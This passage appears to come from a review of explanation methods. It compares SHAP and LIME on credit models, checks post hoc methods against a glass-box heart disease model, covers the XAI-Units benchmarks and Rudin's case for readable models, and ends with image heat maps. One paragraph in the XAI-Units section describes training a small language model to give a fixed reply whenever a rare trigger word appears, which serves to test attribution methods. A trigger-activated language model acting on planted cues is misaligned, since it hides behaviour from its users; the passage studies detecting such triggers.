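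| Method | Look-alikes accepted | Average change in predicted risk | Applicants approved after the change | Share of comparisons that beat correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 100% |
| All SHAP tools | 9% | −3 points | 11% | 96% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 56% |
| Random features | 33% | 0 points | 2% | |

The four tools that used the largest positive SHAP values did best on both tests. The worst of them had 6% of its look-alikes accepted, compared with 20% for the best LIME tool. The worst LIME tool had 42% accepted, which was worse than random features.

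LIME may have done poorly on the perturbation test partly because it got the direction of change wrong. The tools reported whether each feature should go up or down, so LIME could identify an important feature but give the wrong direction, and changing the feature that way would raise the risk. But LIME was also close to random on the nearest-neighbour test, which doesn't use the direction.

With only three LIME tools, the averages also depend on how a few people set them up, and a better-tuned version might have done better. It is unclear which models the averages cover, because the text describes two complex models and the note to the results mentions four. The 3,000 applicants were also selected using XGBoost alone. The neural network would have accepted some of them, and in those cases an accepted look-alike doesn't indicate a bad explanation. This affects every tool, so it can't easily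 account for the gap between them.

### Positive and absolute SHAP values

Ranking by absolute value can put features that helped an applicant on the list of reasons for refusing him. In this invented case, the average predicted risk is 15% and the applicant's is 18%.

| Feature | SHAP value | Rank among positive values | Rank by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past bankruptcy | −0.08 | | 1 |
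| Recent missed payments | +0.07 | 1 | 2 |
| Mortgage paid on time | −0.06 | | 3 |
| High card use | +0.05 | 2 | 4 |
| Many recent applications | +0.03 | 3 | 5 |
| Short credit history | +0.02 | 4 | 6 |

A tool that ranks features by absolute value would list a rejected applicant's lack of past bankruptcy and his on-time mortgage payments among the reasons for his refusal. Another applicant who matched him on the four features it listed would share two of his strengths and only two of his weaknesses, so the model would be more likely to accept her. The perturbation test would also change "no past bankruptcy" to "past bankruptcy", which would raise his predicted risk.

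The published figures fit this explanation. On the complex models, about 15% and 24% of the look-alikes were accepted for the two tools that ranked by absolute value, compared with 3% to 6% for the tools that used positive values. On the logistic regression, the average predicted risk rose by 8 points when the researchers made the supposed improvements from one of those two tools. A lender explaining a refusal should therefore discard the negative values before ranking.

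The same problem complicates the comparison with LIME. Two of the three LIME tools ranked by absolute value, while the best SHAP group used only positive values, so the gap between 28% and 4% isn't due to the method alone. Still, the best LIME tool did much worse than every SHAP tool that used positive values. Since one of the LIME tools took the sign into account, ignoring the sign can't fully explain LIME's worse results.

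### Results for the logistic regression

LIME did better on the logistic regression. On average, the model accepted 18% of LIME's look-alikes, compared with 8% for all SHAP tools, 9% for those that used positive values and 27% for random features. LIME did better than SHAP on the perturbation test. Changing LIME's four features lowered the predicted risk by 12 points on average and got 16% of the applicants approved, compared with 7 points and 9% for the tools that used positive SHAP values.

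Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME has an advantage because it fits a linear formula, which suits this kind of model. The test probably also helps LIME, because moving a feature by one standard deviation favors tools that find the features to which the model is most sensitive. OpenXAI's ranking by coefficients favored the same kind of tool. If an applicant has missed far more payments than most people, SHAP may correctly rank missed payments first, even though reducing them by one standard deviation removes only a small part of the damage.

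On the logistic regression, the worst of the tools that rank by positive SHAP values had 17% of its look-alikes accepted, and the least effective set of changes lowered the predicted risk by only 1 point. These figures do not fit neatly with Blattner and colleagues' claim that such tools work equally well on simple and complex models.

### Agreement before and after grouping

The researchers also counted how many of their four reasons two tools shared for the same applicant and model. They repeated the count with related features grouped together, so that two different measures of card balances would count as a match. One scheme had 14 groups based on the type of information, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, and another had 56 groups that also separated loan products.

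| Model and method | Same feature | Same group, 14 groups | Same group, 56 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, positive SHAP | 2.38 | 2.71 | 2.60 |
| Logistic, LIME | 1.14 | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| Complex, positive SHAP | 1.79 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Complex, LIME | 0.31 | 1.51 | 1.31 |

Counting related features as the same removed only about a fifth of the disagreement between two tools that used positive SHAP values. They differed on 2.21 of their four reasons before grouping and on 1.75 with 14 groups. The table therefore doesn't support Blattner and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements among the good tools on complex models disappear with such grouping. A much coarser scheme, which only distinguished mortgages, home-equity credit lines, credit cards and everything else, raised agreement to 3.10 of the four reasons, but with only four groups, tools will often match by chance.

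One of the figures for that coarse scheme must be wrong. On complex models, the reported average agreement is 3.51 across all pairs of tools, but only 2.77 between SHAP tools and 2.41 between LIME tools. For all three to be true, a SHAP tool and a LIME tool would have to share an average of 4.3 reasons, but each tool gives only four.

Correlations between features are better evidence that the SHAP tools identified similar problems. On the complex models, when the tools used positive SHAP values, the features that different tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. For LIME, the average was 13, below the 17 for random pairs of features. However, some agreement among the SHAP tools is expected because they are versions of one method.

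Grouping can also change which reason comes first. Suppose late mortgage payments add 9 points to an applicant's risk, but a complex model splits those points evenly among separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each feature then adds only 3 points, so high card use, which adds 4, tops the list. A lender that first adds up the points for related features will correctly rank late mortgage payments above card use. The Wells Fargo procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine similarly combines features into factors, such as credit history, before it divides the score among them.

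In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) keep card balance, credit limit and card use together for a different reason. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create an impossible record. The perturbation test changes features individually, so it may have created such records.

The reasons also depended heavily on which model the lender used. With positive SHAP values, XGBoost and the complex neural network shared only 30% of their reasons for the same applicant. Both sets of reasons may still be accurate, because two models can reach similar risk estimates in different ways. But an applicant refused by two lenders could then receive two accurate letters that give mostly different reasons.

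### Paths to approval within a year

In a separate task, companies had to propose changes for each of the 3,000 applicants, preferably no more than four, that would get the applicant approved within 12 months. The researchers told the companies which features a person could change in a year, in which direction, and how much those features typically changed. Six companies took part in this or the earlier task.

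One company took the four changeable features with the largest positive SHAP values and improved them step by step until the model approved the applicant. Another looked for a group of approved applicants whose records the applicant seemed able to match. Others used software that searches for counterfactuals automatically.

| Model | Changes per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
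|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

A few extreme tools strongly affect these averages. For XGBoost, one tool got 98% of the applicants approved by proposing 235 changes per applicant, too many for anyone to use as advice. The least successful tool proposed only four changes and got 7% approved. On the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but 52% of its changes were larger than any seen in the data over a year.

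Changing four features seldom reverses a refusal by a complex model because each feature has little effect. In the perturbation test, improving the four features with the largest positive SHAP values lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points. That would be enough to reverse the refusal of an applicant with a risk of 13%, but an applicant at 30% would still have a risk of 26%. The random sample included people far above the limit, and the researchers didn't report separate results for those who had narrowly missed it.

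Changing four features and nothing else also understates what a person could achieve. Someone who pays down her cards improves her current balance, her card use and eventually her average card use over the year, but the test might change only one of these. The test can also overstate the benefit. She might pay off the cards with a personal loan, and the new debt would cancel much of the gain. Predicting the real effect requires knowing how one change causes others, which correlations in the data can't show.

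Getting applicants approved by a complex model doesn't always take hundreds of changes. On one of the models companies had built themselves, three changes per applicant got 31% of applicants approved, and only 1% of the changes were larger than any in the data. The models are labeled anonymously, so it's unclear what kind this one was.

The features in these plans often differed from the reasons for refusal. For the XGBoost model, a company's plan typically shared one feature with the four reasons the company gave, and for 37% of applicants it shared none. This mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since a past default can be the main reason for a refusal even though the applicant can't undo it.

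Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use the term "reasons without recourse" for explanations that don't show a refused applicant any way to gain approval. In one example, an XGBoost model trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset rejects an applicant. The four features with the largest SHAP values include age and card use. The applicant can't change some of the four, and no possible change to any of the others would lead to approval. Changing either of two features outside the top four, monthly income or having several credit lines, could reverse the decision.

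They propose ranking features by a responsiveness score:

responsiveness = feasible changes to the feature that lead to approval / all feasible changes to the feature

In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve him with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, while his age scores 0 because he can't change it.

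The score counts a small rise in income and an enormous one equally unless someone sets realistic limits. It also considers only one feature at a time, so it is zero for every feature if the applicant needs to change several together. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning such applicants that no single change will be enough. Given the results of Blattner and colleagues, that could apply to a large share of the people a complex model refuses. Other people can't get approved whatever they do, for example if the model refuses everyone over 60. Cheon and colleagues would report those cases to developers or regulators, which would reveal a serious problem that a list of SHAP values could easily hide.

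In FinRegLab's fairness tests, some companies identified the features that contributed most to differences between racial groups and recommended dropping them. Dropping them made the models much less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for alternative models did better because they could adjust many features at once.

### What the evaluation left out

The tests could only compare the tools with one another and with the controls. On average, 4% of look-alikes were accepted, which shows that the four reasons captured much of what mattered. They may not have been the four most important reasons, since another set might have done equally well.

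The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies. The tools might do better in normal use, because staff who can see that a feature counts late mortgage payments may combine it with other features or reject an implausible reason.

A lender has to reduce hundreds of technical features to a few reasons that applicants can read, such as "insufficient number of credit references", and an accurate explanation can become misleading at that stage. Nobody in the study did this translation, and few of the companies offered it. The study therefore supports using positive SHAP values to find the features behind a refusal, but it didn't test whether the resulting letters would be accurate or whether applicants would understand them.

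It also left out models designed to be readable. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) shortened an equation with up to 42 features into simpler rules on four financial datasets. Dropping the weakest features reduced accuracy very little. Some of the simplest rules still predicted well but ranked people differently from the original equation. A lender could use such a rule to make decisions, but shouldn't present it as an explanation of decisions made with the original equation.

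### Evidence from later studies

Later work on credit data mostly measures stability, so it can't confirm that SHAP is more faithful than LIME, but it does show where both become unreliable. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) tested the effect of class imbalance by making defaults progressively rarer in British mortgage data from 2016 to 2020. Both LIME and SHAP became less stable, and two public credit datasets gave similar results. About 15% of the people in FinRegLab's data defaulted, so SHAP may not do as well on the model of a mortgage lender whose customers rarely default.

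*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compares the stability of LIME and SHAP on tree ensembles, using German Credit and other imbalanced business data. LIME was less stable than SHAP throughout. The benchmark on 32 datasets found the reverse, but it ran KernelSHAP with too few samples. On German Credit, LIME's stability score ranged from 0.64 for LightGBM to 0.79 for a random forest, where higher means more stable.

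Even SHAP gives some reasons that are less stable than others. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which uses credit card data from Taiwan, the strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks across different models, but the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. A lender that retrains its model might therefore keep giving the same first reason but change the third or fourth.

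The choice of baseline, the group an applicant is compared with, can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files and looked at a refused applicant with a recent serious delinquency and card use of 53%. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the difference in score. When they used the same model but compared the applicant only with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories, and whose card use averaged 27%, revolving credit (card balance, limit and use together) contributed most. FinRegLab's tests don't establish which comparison a lender should use, so two lenders could both follow its best-performing method and give this applicant different main reasons.

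## A heart disease screening model whose correct explanation is known

Blattner and colleagues had no correct explanations to check the credit tools against. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the explanation methods on a glass-box model and comparing the results with the model's actual calculation. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues did this with a heart disease screening model in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). They also tested whether the glass-box model was as accurate as more complex ones, and found that two features had inflated the accuracy figures usually reported for this kind of screening.

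### Two features that gave the answer away

The data come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's annual telephone survey of American adults. In 2022, 442,067 people answered whether they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, and 25,108 (5.7%) said yes. The models predict that answer from up to 39 other answers, on topics such as age, sex, smoking and general health.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained or ran ten models: two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest, three boosted tree ensembles, a neural network, an explainable boosting machine and two tabular foundation models. The foundation models are large pretrained networks that predict new cases from example rows, without further training. The explainable boosting machine is the glass-box model, and its terms provide what *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls exact local explanations.

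Earlier studies of this survey reported an AUC of about 0.89. All ten models reached that level when given all 39 features. But one feature recorded whether a person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and another recorded whether they had received a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack. This is called target leakage, where a feature contains information that exists only because the outcome has already happened. The model then identifies existing heart patients rather than people who may be at risk.

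| Features used | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost | Logistic regression | TabICL (foundation model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.8927 | 0.8930 | 0.8911 | 0.8933 |
| 37, without the heart diagnosis and chest scan | 0.8430 | 0.8430 | 0.8405 | 0.8440 |
| 36, also without past strokes | 0.8354 | 0.8353 | 0.8326 | 0.8359 |
| 15 that people can report without medical records | 0.8225 | 0.8223 | 0.8192 | 0.8222 |

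Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. AUC understates the loss in performance because heart attacks are rare in the data. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the people a model flags really had a heart attack, fell from 0.421 to 0.263 for the glass-box model.

A faithful explanation might not have exposed this problem, because it would probably have ranked the heart diagnosis near the top, and a doctor would have found that plausible. To see the mistake, someone has to check when each fact becomes known, which no explanation method does.

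Even 0.843 may be too high, because a heart attack can also change a person's general health, smoking habits and ability to walk, and all of these stayed in the data. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage probably remains. They also point out that the survey can't include people who died of a heart attack or never received a diagnosis, so it can't show how well the models would find the people a screening program most needs to reach.

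### Accuracy of the glass-box model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.005 in AUC would be too small to matter. The glass-box model stayed within this margin of every alternative for every set of features. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took over 19 minutes. When they applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, no model's AUC fell by more than 0.0016.

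Removing the two leaking features slightly widened the gap between the best and worst models, from 0.0028 to 0.0045. The paper says the removal "collapsed" the models into a narrow band, but they were already nearly tied. Plain logistic regression also came within 0.0035 of the best model. More complex models gain little on these data, so the near-tie is good evidence for using a glass-box model on similar surveys but weak evidence about tasks with more complicated patterns.

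A readable model can still make unfair decisions. The researchers set a threshold meant to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks. At the reported error rates, only about one in seven of the people flagged would have had one. In one run, the glass-box model caught 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's, and XGBoost had nearly the same gap. Because the glass-box model is a sum of terms, the researchers could delete every term that involved sex, but a gap of about 4 percentage points remained because other features carry similar information. Adding a separate correction for women and men reduced the gap to 1 point. The readable terms helped show where the gap came from, but they weren't needed to close it, since separate thresholds for women and men did about as well and also worked for XGBoost.

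### Post hoc methods against the exact ranking

The glass-box model also gives a known ranking of its features. A feature's importance in such a model is usually measured as the average absolute value of its term. If the smoking term adds 0.8 for the 20% of people who smoke and subtracts 0.2 for everyone else, its importance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and LIME, which see only a model's outputs, on the glass-box model and compared the resulting rankings with the exact one. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of features:

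τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. If the correct order is age, general health, sex and smoking, and a method returns age, sex, smoking and general health, then four pairs match and two are reversed, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1.

| Method, run on the glass-box model | Samples | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
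|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | Any number tested | About 0.63 | 81% |

The last column follows from the formula if there are no ties. KernelSHAP improved with more samples but LIME did not, so LIME's errors were not caused by too few samples.

LIME's top ten features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the correct top ten. This index divides the number of features the two lists share by the number of distinct features across both. If the lists share six features, they contain 14 distinct ones, and 6/14 is 0.43, so LIME found about six of the ten. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say LIME got roughly half of them wrong, which is a little harsh.

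They also report a tau of 0.884 for TreeSHAP, but this figure doesn't belong in the table. They used TreeSHAP to explain XGBoost, then compared the resulting ranking with that of the glass-box model. The two models make very similar predictions but may rely on the features to different degrees. A perfect explanation of XGBoost could therefore score less than 1, and we can't conclude from 0.884 that TreeSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP.

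How to read the KernelSHAP result depends on what "samples" means. TreeSHAP doesn't need random copies of a case, yet its results go up to 10,000 "explanation samples", so the term probably refers to how many people's explanations the researchers averaged. If so, part of KernelSHAP's error at 25 samples arose because 25 people can't represent the whole survey, and each individual explanation could still have been accurate.

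The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to KernelSHAP and LIME. The glass-box model lists joint effects separately, while KernelSHAP divides them among the features, so their rankings could differ even without sampling error. LIME's coefficients depend on its kernel width and describe a local trend rather than the average size of a term.

The glass-box model gives an exact breakdown of every person's result, so the researchers could have checked the explanations person by person, which would have been more useful for patients. They published only the comparison of overall rankings, in which errors for different people can cancel out, so a high tau doesn't guarantee that a particular patient would get the right reasons for their result.

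### Small models with known behavior

A model trained on survey data mixes many kinds of behavior, so it's hard to tell which of them caused an explanation method's errors. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check one small function at a time. They built neural networks by hand so that each shows a single known behavior, and worked out the correct attributions from a formula. A network built this way always follows its known rule, while a model trained on OpenXAI's artificial data may not learn the rule behind the data.

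The table shows errors on the handmade networks, so 0 is a perfect score. The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

| Behavior tested | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features that don't affect the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
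| One feature changes another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero has a meaning | 0 | 11.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All conditions must be true | 0 | 0.094 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Any one condition is enough | 0 | 3.287 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

No method passed the cancellation test. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose normal temperature would usually lower the predicted risk of death, but who has just taken a fever-reducing drug, so the reading means little. If the temperature lowers the predicted risk by 10 points and the drug cancels this, their formula gives −10 to the temperature and +10 to the drug. Gradient methods can give 0 to both because the drug input switches off the part of the network that responds to temperature, and a reader would then not learn that the drug mattered.

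Shapley values would be −5 and +5, the averages over the two possible orders. If the temperature comes first, the two effects are −10 and +10, and if the drug comes first, both are 0. Each value is off by half as much as with the gradient methods, so the squared error should be a quarter as large. The reported errors of 0.055 and 0.175 roughly fit this.

But −5 and +5 are wrong only if the formula's order is the right one. The same problem affects the test in which one feature changes another's weight. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 2 for young applicants and by 5 for older ones, so an older applicant with a salary of 10 gets an output of 50. The formula in *XAI-Units* assigns all 50 to salary and nothing to age, because age has no effect on someone with a salary of zero. The Shapley value assigns 35 to salary and 15 to age. Both are reasonable ways to divide a joint effect,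 so the benchmark partly measures whether a method divides it the way the benchmark's designers prefer.

KernelSHAP's much larger errors are harder to justify, because it estimates the same values as Shapley sampling and should have the same error with enough samples. Too few samples is a more likely cause than the one Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to a nonlinear model. Their explanation can't be the whole reason, since KernelSHAP's weights are designed to recover Shapley values for nonlinear models too.

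The test of meaningful zeros also has a flaw. It is meant to check whether a method gives credit to a feature whose value is 0, such as the heart rate of a patient in cardiac arrest. But the published formula defines a feature's correct attribution as the change in output when the feature is reset to 0. Resetting a feature that is already 0 changes nothing, so its correct attribution under this formula is always 0.

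Integrated gradients passed most of the tests, but its success doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. When Lee and colleagues trained a network to change a feature's weight in the same way, the error of integrated gradients rose from 0 to 0.084, while Shapley sampling's error hardly changed (0.073 and 0.074). Integrated gradients runs the network on in-between values, such as an applicant who is half young and half old. Two networks can give the same outputs for all real applicants but different outputs for these in-between values.

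The clearest success of *XAI-Units* was finding a bug in the Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backward through a network by comparing each unit's activity with a baseline. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on the test with irrelevant features because Captum applied a normalization step in the wrong place. Once the researchers moved the step, the error dropped to 0. On real data, nobody could have been sure that the method was at fault, because a strange explanation might reflect a strange model.

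They also trained a small language model to give a fixed one-word reply whenever a rare trigger word appears. An ideal explanation of the reply would give all the credit to that word. Ablation scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. No method scored above 0.08 on a version that was trained less aggressively and kept more of its general ability.

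### What an explanation can tell people about other cases

Doctors and patients would want to use an exactly correct explanation of the model's prediction for one patient to draw conclusions about other cases, such as what the model would predict if the patient lost weight. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is justified.

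They start with a set F of all the functions the model could be, given what the reader knows about it. F might contain all decision trees with at most three levels, for instance. The reader then sees the prediction f(x₀) for a patient x₀, and after that an explanation E(f, x₀). Each rules out some of the functions:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

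Almost any explanation rules out something, so they set a stricter condition. For n other patients drawn at random, the functions in F_predict can produce certain combinations of predictions. If the functions in F_explain can produce all the same combinations, the reader has learned nothing about those patients from the explanation. An explanation is informative for n patients if there is a positive probability of drawing a group for which some combination is no longer possible. A method is informative for F if this holds for its explanations once n is large enough.

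A small example shows why the choice of F matters. Suppose a model predicts risk from age x, measured in decades, and a 60-year-old gets a risk of 0.20 and a gradient of 0.05. If the reader knows the model is linear, it must be

f(x) = 0.05x − 0.10

and the reader can work out that a 70-year-old gets 0.25. Now suppose the model could also have tiny ripples:

g(x) = 0.05x − 0.10 − 0.001 × sin(100(x − 6))

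This model also predicts 0.20 for the 60-year-old, and its predictions never differ from the first model's by more than 0.001. But its gradient at age 60 is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The explanation would suggest that risk falls with age, although it rises for practically everyone. If such ripples are possible, we can't infer anything about other patients from the gradient at one point.

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for several methods:

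| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | Limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| SHAP, interventional | A decision tree of any depth, or an additive model made from such trees | That the tree has at most K levels |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | That the tree has at most K levels |
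| Nearest counterfactual | | Only that the model is a tree or a continuous function |

The nearest counterfactual does better because every case closer to the patient gets the same decision as the patient, but most search software isn't guaranteed to find it. For methods that are not informative about a large class of functions, collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

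For additive models, SHAP recovers the terms exactly, apart from subtracting each term's average. But you can know what an age of 60 adds to the risk without knowing what an age of 61 adds, so an explanation can be completely faithful and still not support the conclusions people want to draw from it. Publishing the whole curve for age would solve this, and a glass-box model makes that possible.

The theorem's strict assumptions limit what it implies for the heart disease model. It covers tabular data in which features vary continuously and every combination of feature values is possible. The proof for SHAP relies on other patients almost never sharing an exact value with the patient in question, but in the survey about half of them share the patient's sex. Günther and colleagues found that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant within the cells of a fixed grid, which are closer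 to survey answers.

"Informative" is also a weak guarantee, because an informative explanation only has to rule something out, and that may be of no use to the patient. The proof for trees with K levels needs about 2ᴷ cases, which is 8 for three levels but over a quadrillion for 50. The negative results concern certainty, so a developer who has good reason to believe that a model is smooth can still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues accept such explanations for debugging and exploring data. For high-stakes decisions, they advise supplying something besides the explanation, such as a guarantee about how quickly the model's output can change.

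### Rudin's argument for glass-box models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by not using such models. Her argument has five premises:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model.
2. Even a correct explanation may leave out how the model uses the information.
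3. People can't easily combine a black box's score with facts the model doesn't have.
4. Complicated models invite mistakes, and those mistakes are hard to find.
5. When the data consist of meaningful features, a glass-box model is usually about as accurate.

She concludes that people should use glass-box models for high-stakes decisions.

The claim that explanations can't match the model applies best to explanations that imitate the model with a simpler one. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases. Even when its predictions match the model's, they can be based on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may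 not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

The claim is less convincing against SHAP, which isn't meant to imitate the whole model. A SHAP value can be an exact answer to a narrow question. The results of Günther and colleagues support Rudin better here, since they show that people may learn little about other cases even from exact answers.

Rudin's points about outside facts and mistakes apply to more than black boxes. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the formula may not realize this. It also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. But Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so these problems come from its secrecy and length. At the same error rate, a published glass-box model with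 37 inputs would still have an error in about 31% of files.

Most of the disagreement is about accuracy. Rudin cites three rules, based only on age, sex and number of past offenses, that together predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than switching algorithms would have.

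Rudin's critics answer that many real problems are too complicated for a glass-box model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can understand how it works. If an opaque model would save more lives, refusing to use it also harms patients. Rudin writes that some high-stakes task might need a black box but that she hasn't come across one, so the two sides mainly disagree about how often black boxes are much more accurate.

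### Recent evidence on the accuracy gap

*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as contentious. The accuracy gap between black-box and glass-box models depends heavily on the data and on which glass-box model people try. In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree on all seven tabular datasets, by 0.015 to 0.19 in F1. On the dataset with the largest gap, XGBoost scored 0.638, the decision tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224.

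*XNNTab* introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which scored 0.634 on that dataset. With this network included, the gap was 0.02 or less on six of the seven datasets. This supports Rudin's view that researchers often give up on glass-box models too early. However, Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies here, so someone has to check that people can follow such a network.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It shows how much work finding a good glass-box model can take, but it included no black box, so it can't measure the gap between the two kinds of model. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default or disease, no method was consistently best, and the properties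 of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would do best, so a hospital or bank would have to try several.

Rudin's case is weaker where data are plentiful and individual features, such as pixels in an image, have no meaning on their own. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally do best with plentiful data, while additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. Credit data may fall in between. In FinRegLab's test, XGBoost was clearly more accurate than logistic regression, but it used far more features. The test didn't include an explainable boosting machine, so the accuracy gap doesn't show that lenders need a black box.

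Glass-box models can also be too long to read, like the 42-feature formula for loan defaults that Lumadjeng and colleagues shortened. Cutting it to seven features lowered its precision-recall score only from 0.886 to 0.885. Turning those seven into a point scorecard by splitting each at its median lowered the score to 0.329, and the scorecard's ranking of borrowers had a tau of just 0.21 with the original ranking. Better cutoffs might have reduced this drop.

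The short formula also makes it easy to spot a problem like the one in the heart data. Its strongest features include the total interest received and the time since the last payment, neither of which a lender can know when deciding whether to grant a loan. The model may be useful for monitoring existing loans, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would judge applicants.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate glass-box model exists. This would be hard to enforce because a regulator would have to decide what counts as readable and how small a difference in accuracy to ignore. Her weaker proposal is more practical. It would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate glass-box models are on the same task. For the heart survey, that report would show a difference of 0.001 between the explainable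 boosting machine and the best model.

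## Explanation methods on medical images

A doctor can discuss the heart disease survey's features one by one, such as age and smoking, but can't do the same with the pixel values in a medical scan. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a model 150,528 of these values, and nobody could use an explanation that attributes 0.002 of a cancer risk to one of them. Explanations of image models are therefore usually heat maps, also called saliency maps, which color each part of the image by its importance for the prediction.

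Researchers can also test a heat map for localization by measuring how well it matches a radiologist's outline of a tumor.

### Grad-CAM and attention maps

Most methods for tables also run on pixels. Ablation, for example, becomes occlusion, which covers one square of the picture after another. Grad-CAM, by contrast, was designed for images. *Grad-CAM* comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016) and was built for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Their last filters produce a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, and each grid shows where the network found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM combines them:

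αₖ = average of ∂(score of the diagnosis)/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid

map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is feature map k. Suppose a network has one feature map for spiky edges, with α = 0.5, and one for smooth tissue, with α = −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to 0, so the final map leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the grid in ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Software then stretches the grid smoothly over the image, which makes the final map look more precise than it is.

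Vision transformers work differently. They cut the picture into square patches, and in each layer every patch takes in information from the others, in proportion to attention weights. Attention rollout, one of the methods that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested, follows these weights through the layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) × R_(L−1)

A_L holds the attention weights of layer L, and the identity matrix I represents the information each patch keeps. The result estimates how much each patch contributed to the summary from which the model makes its prediction. But the formula doesn't include a diagnosis, so the map is the same for "malignant" and "benign".

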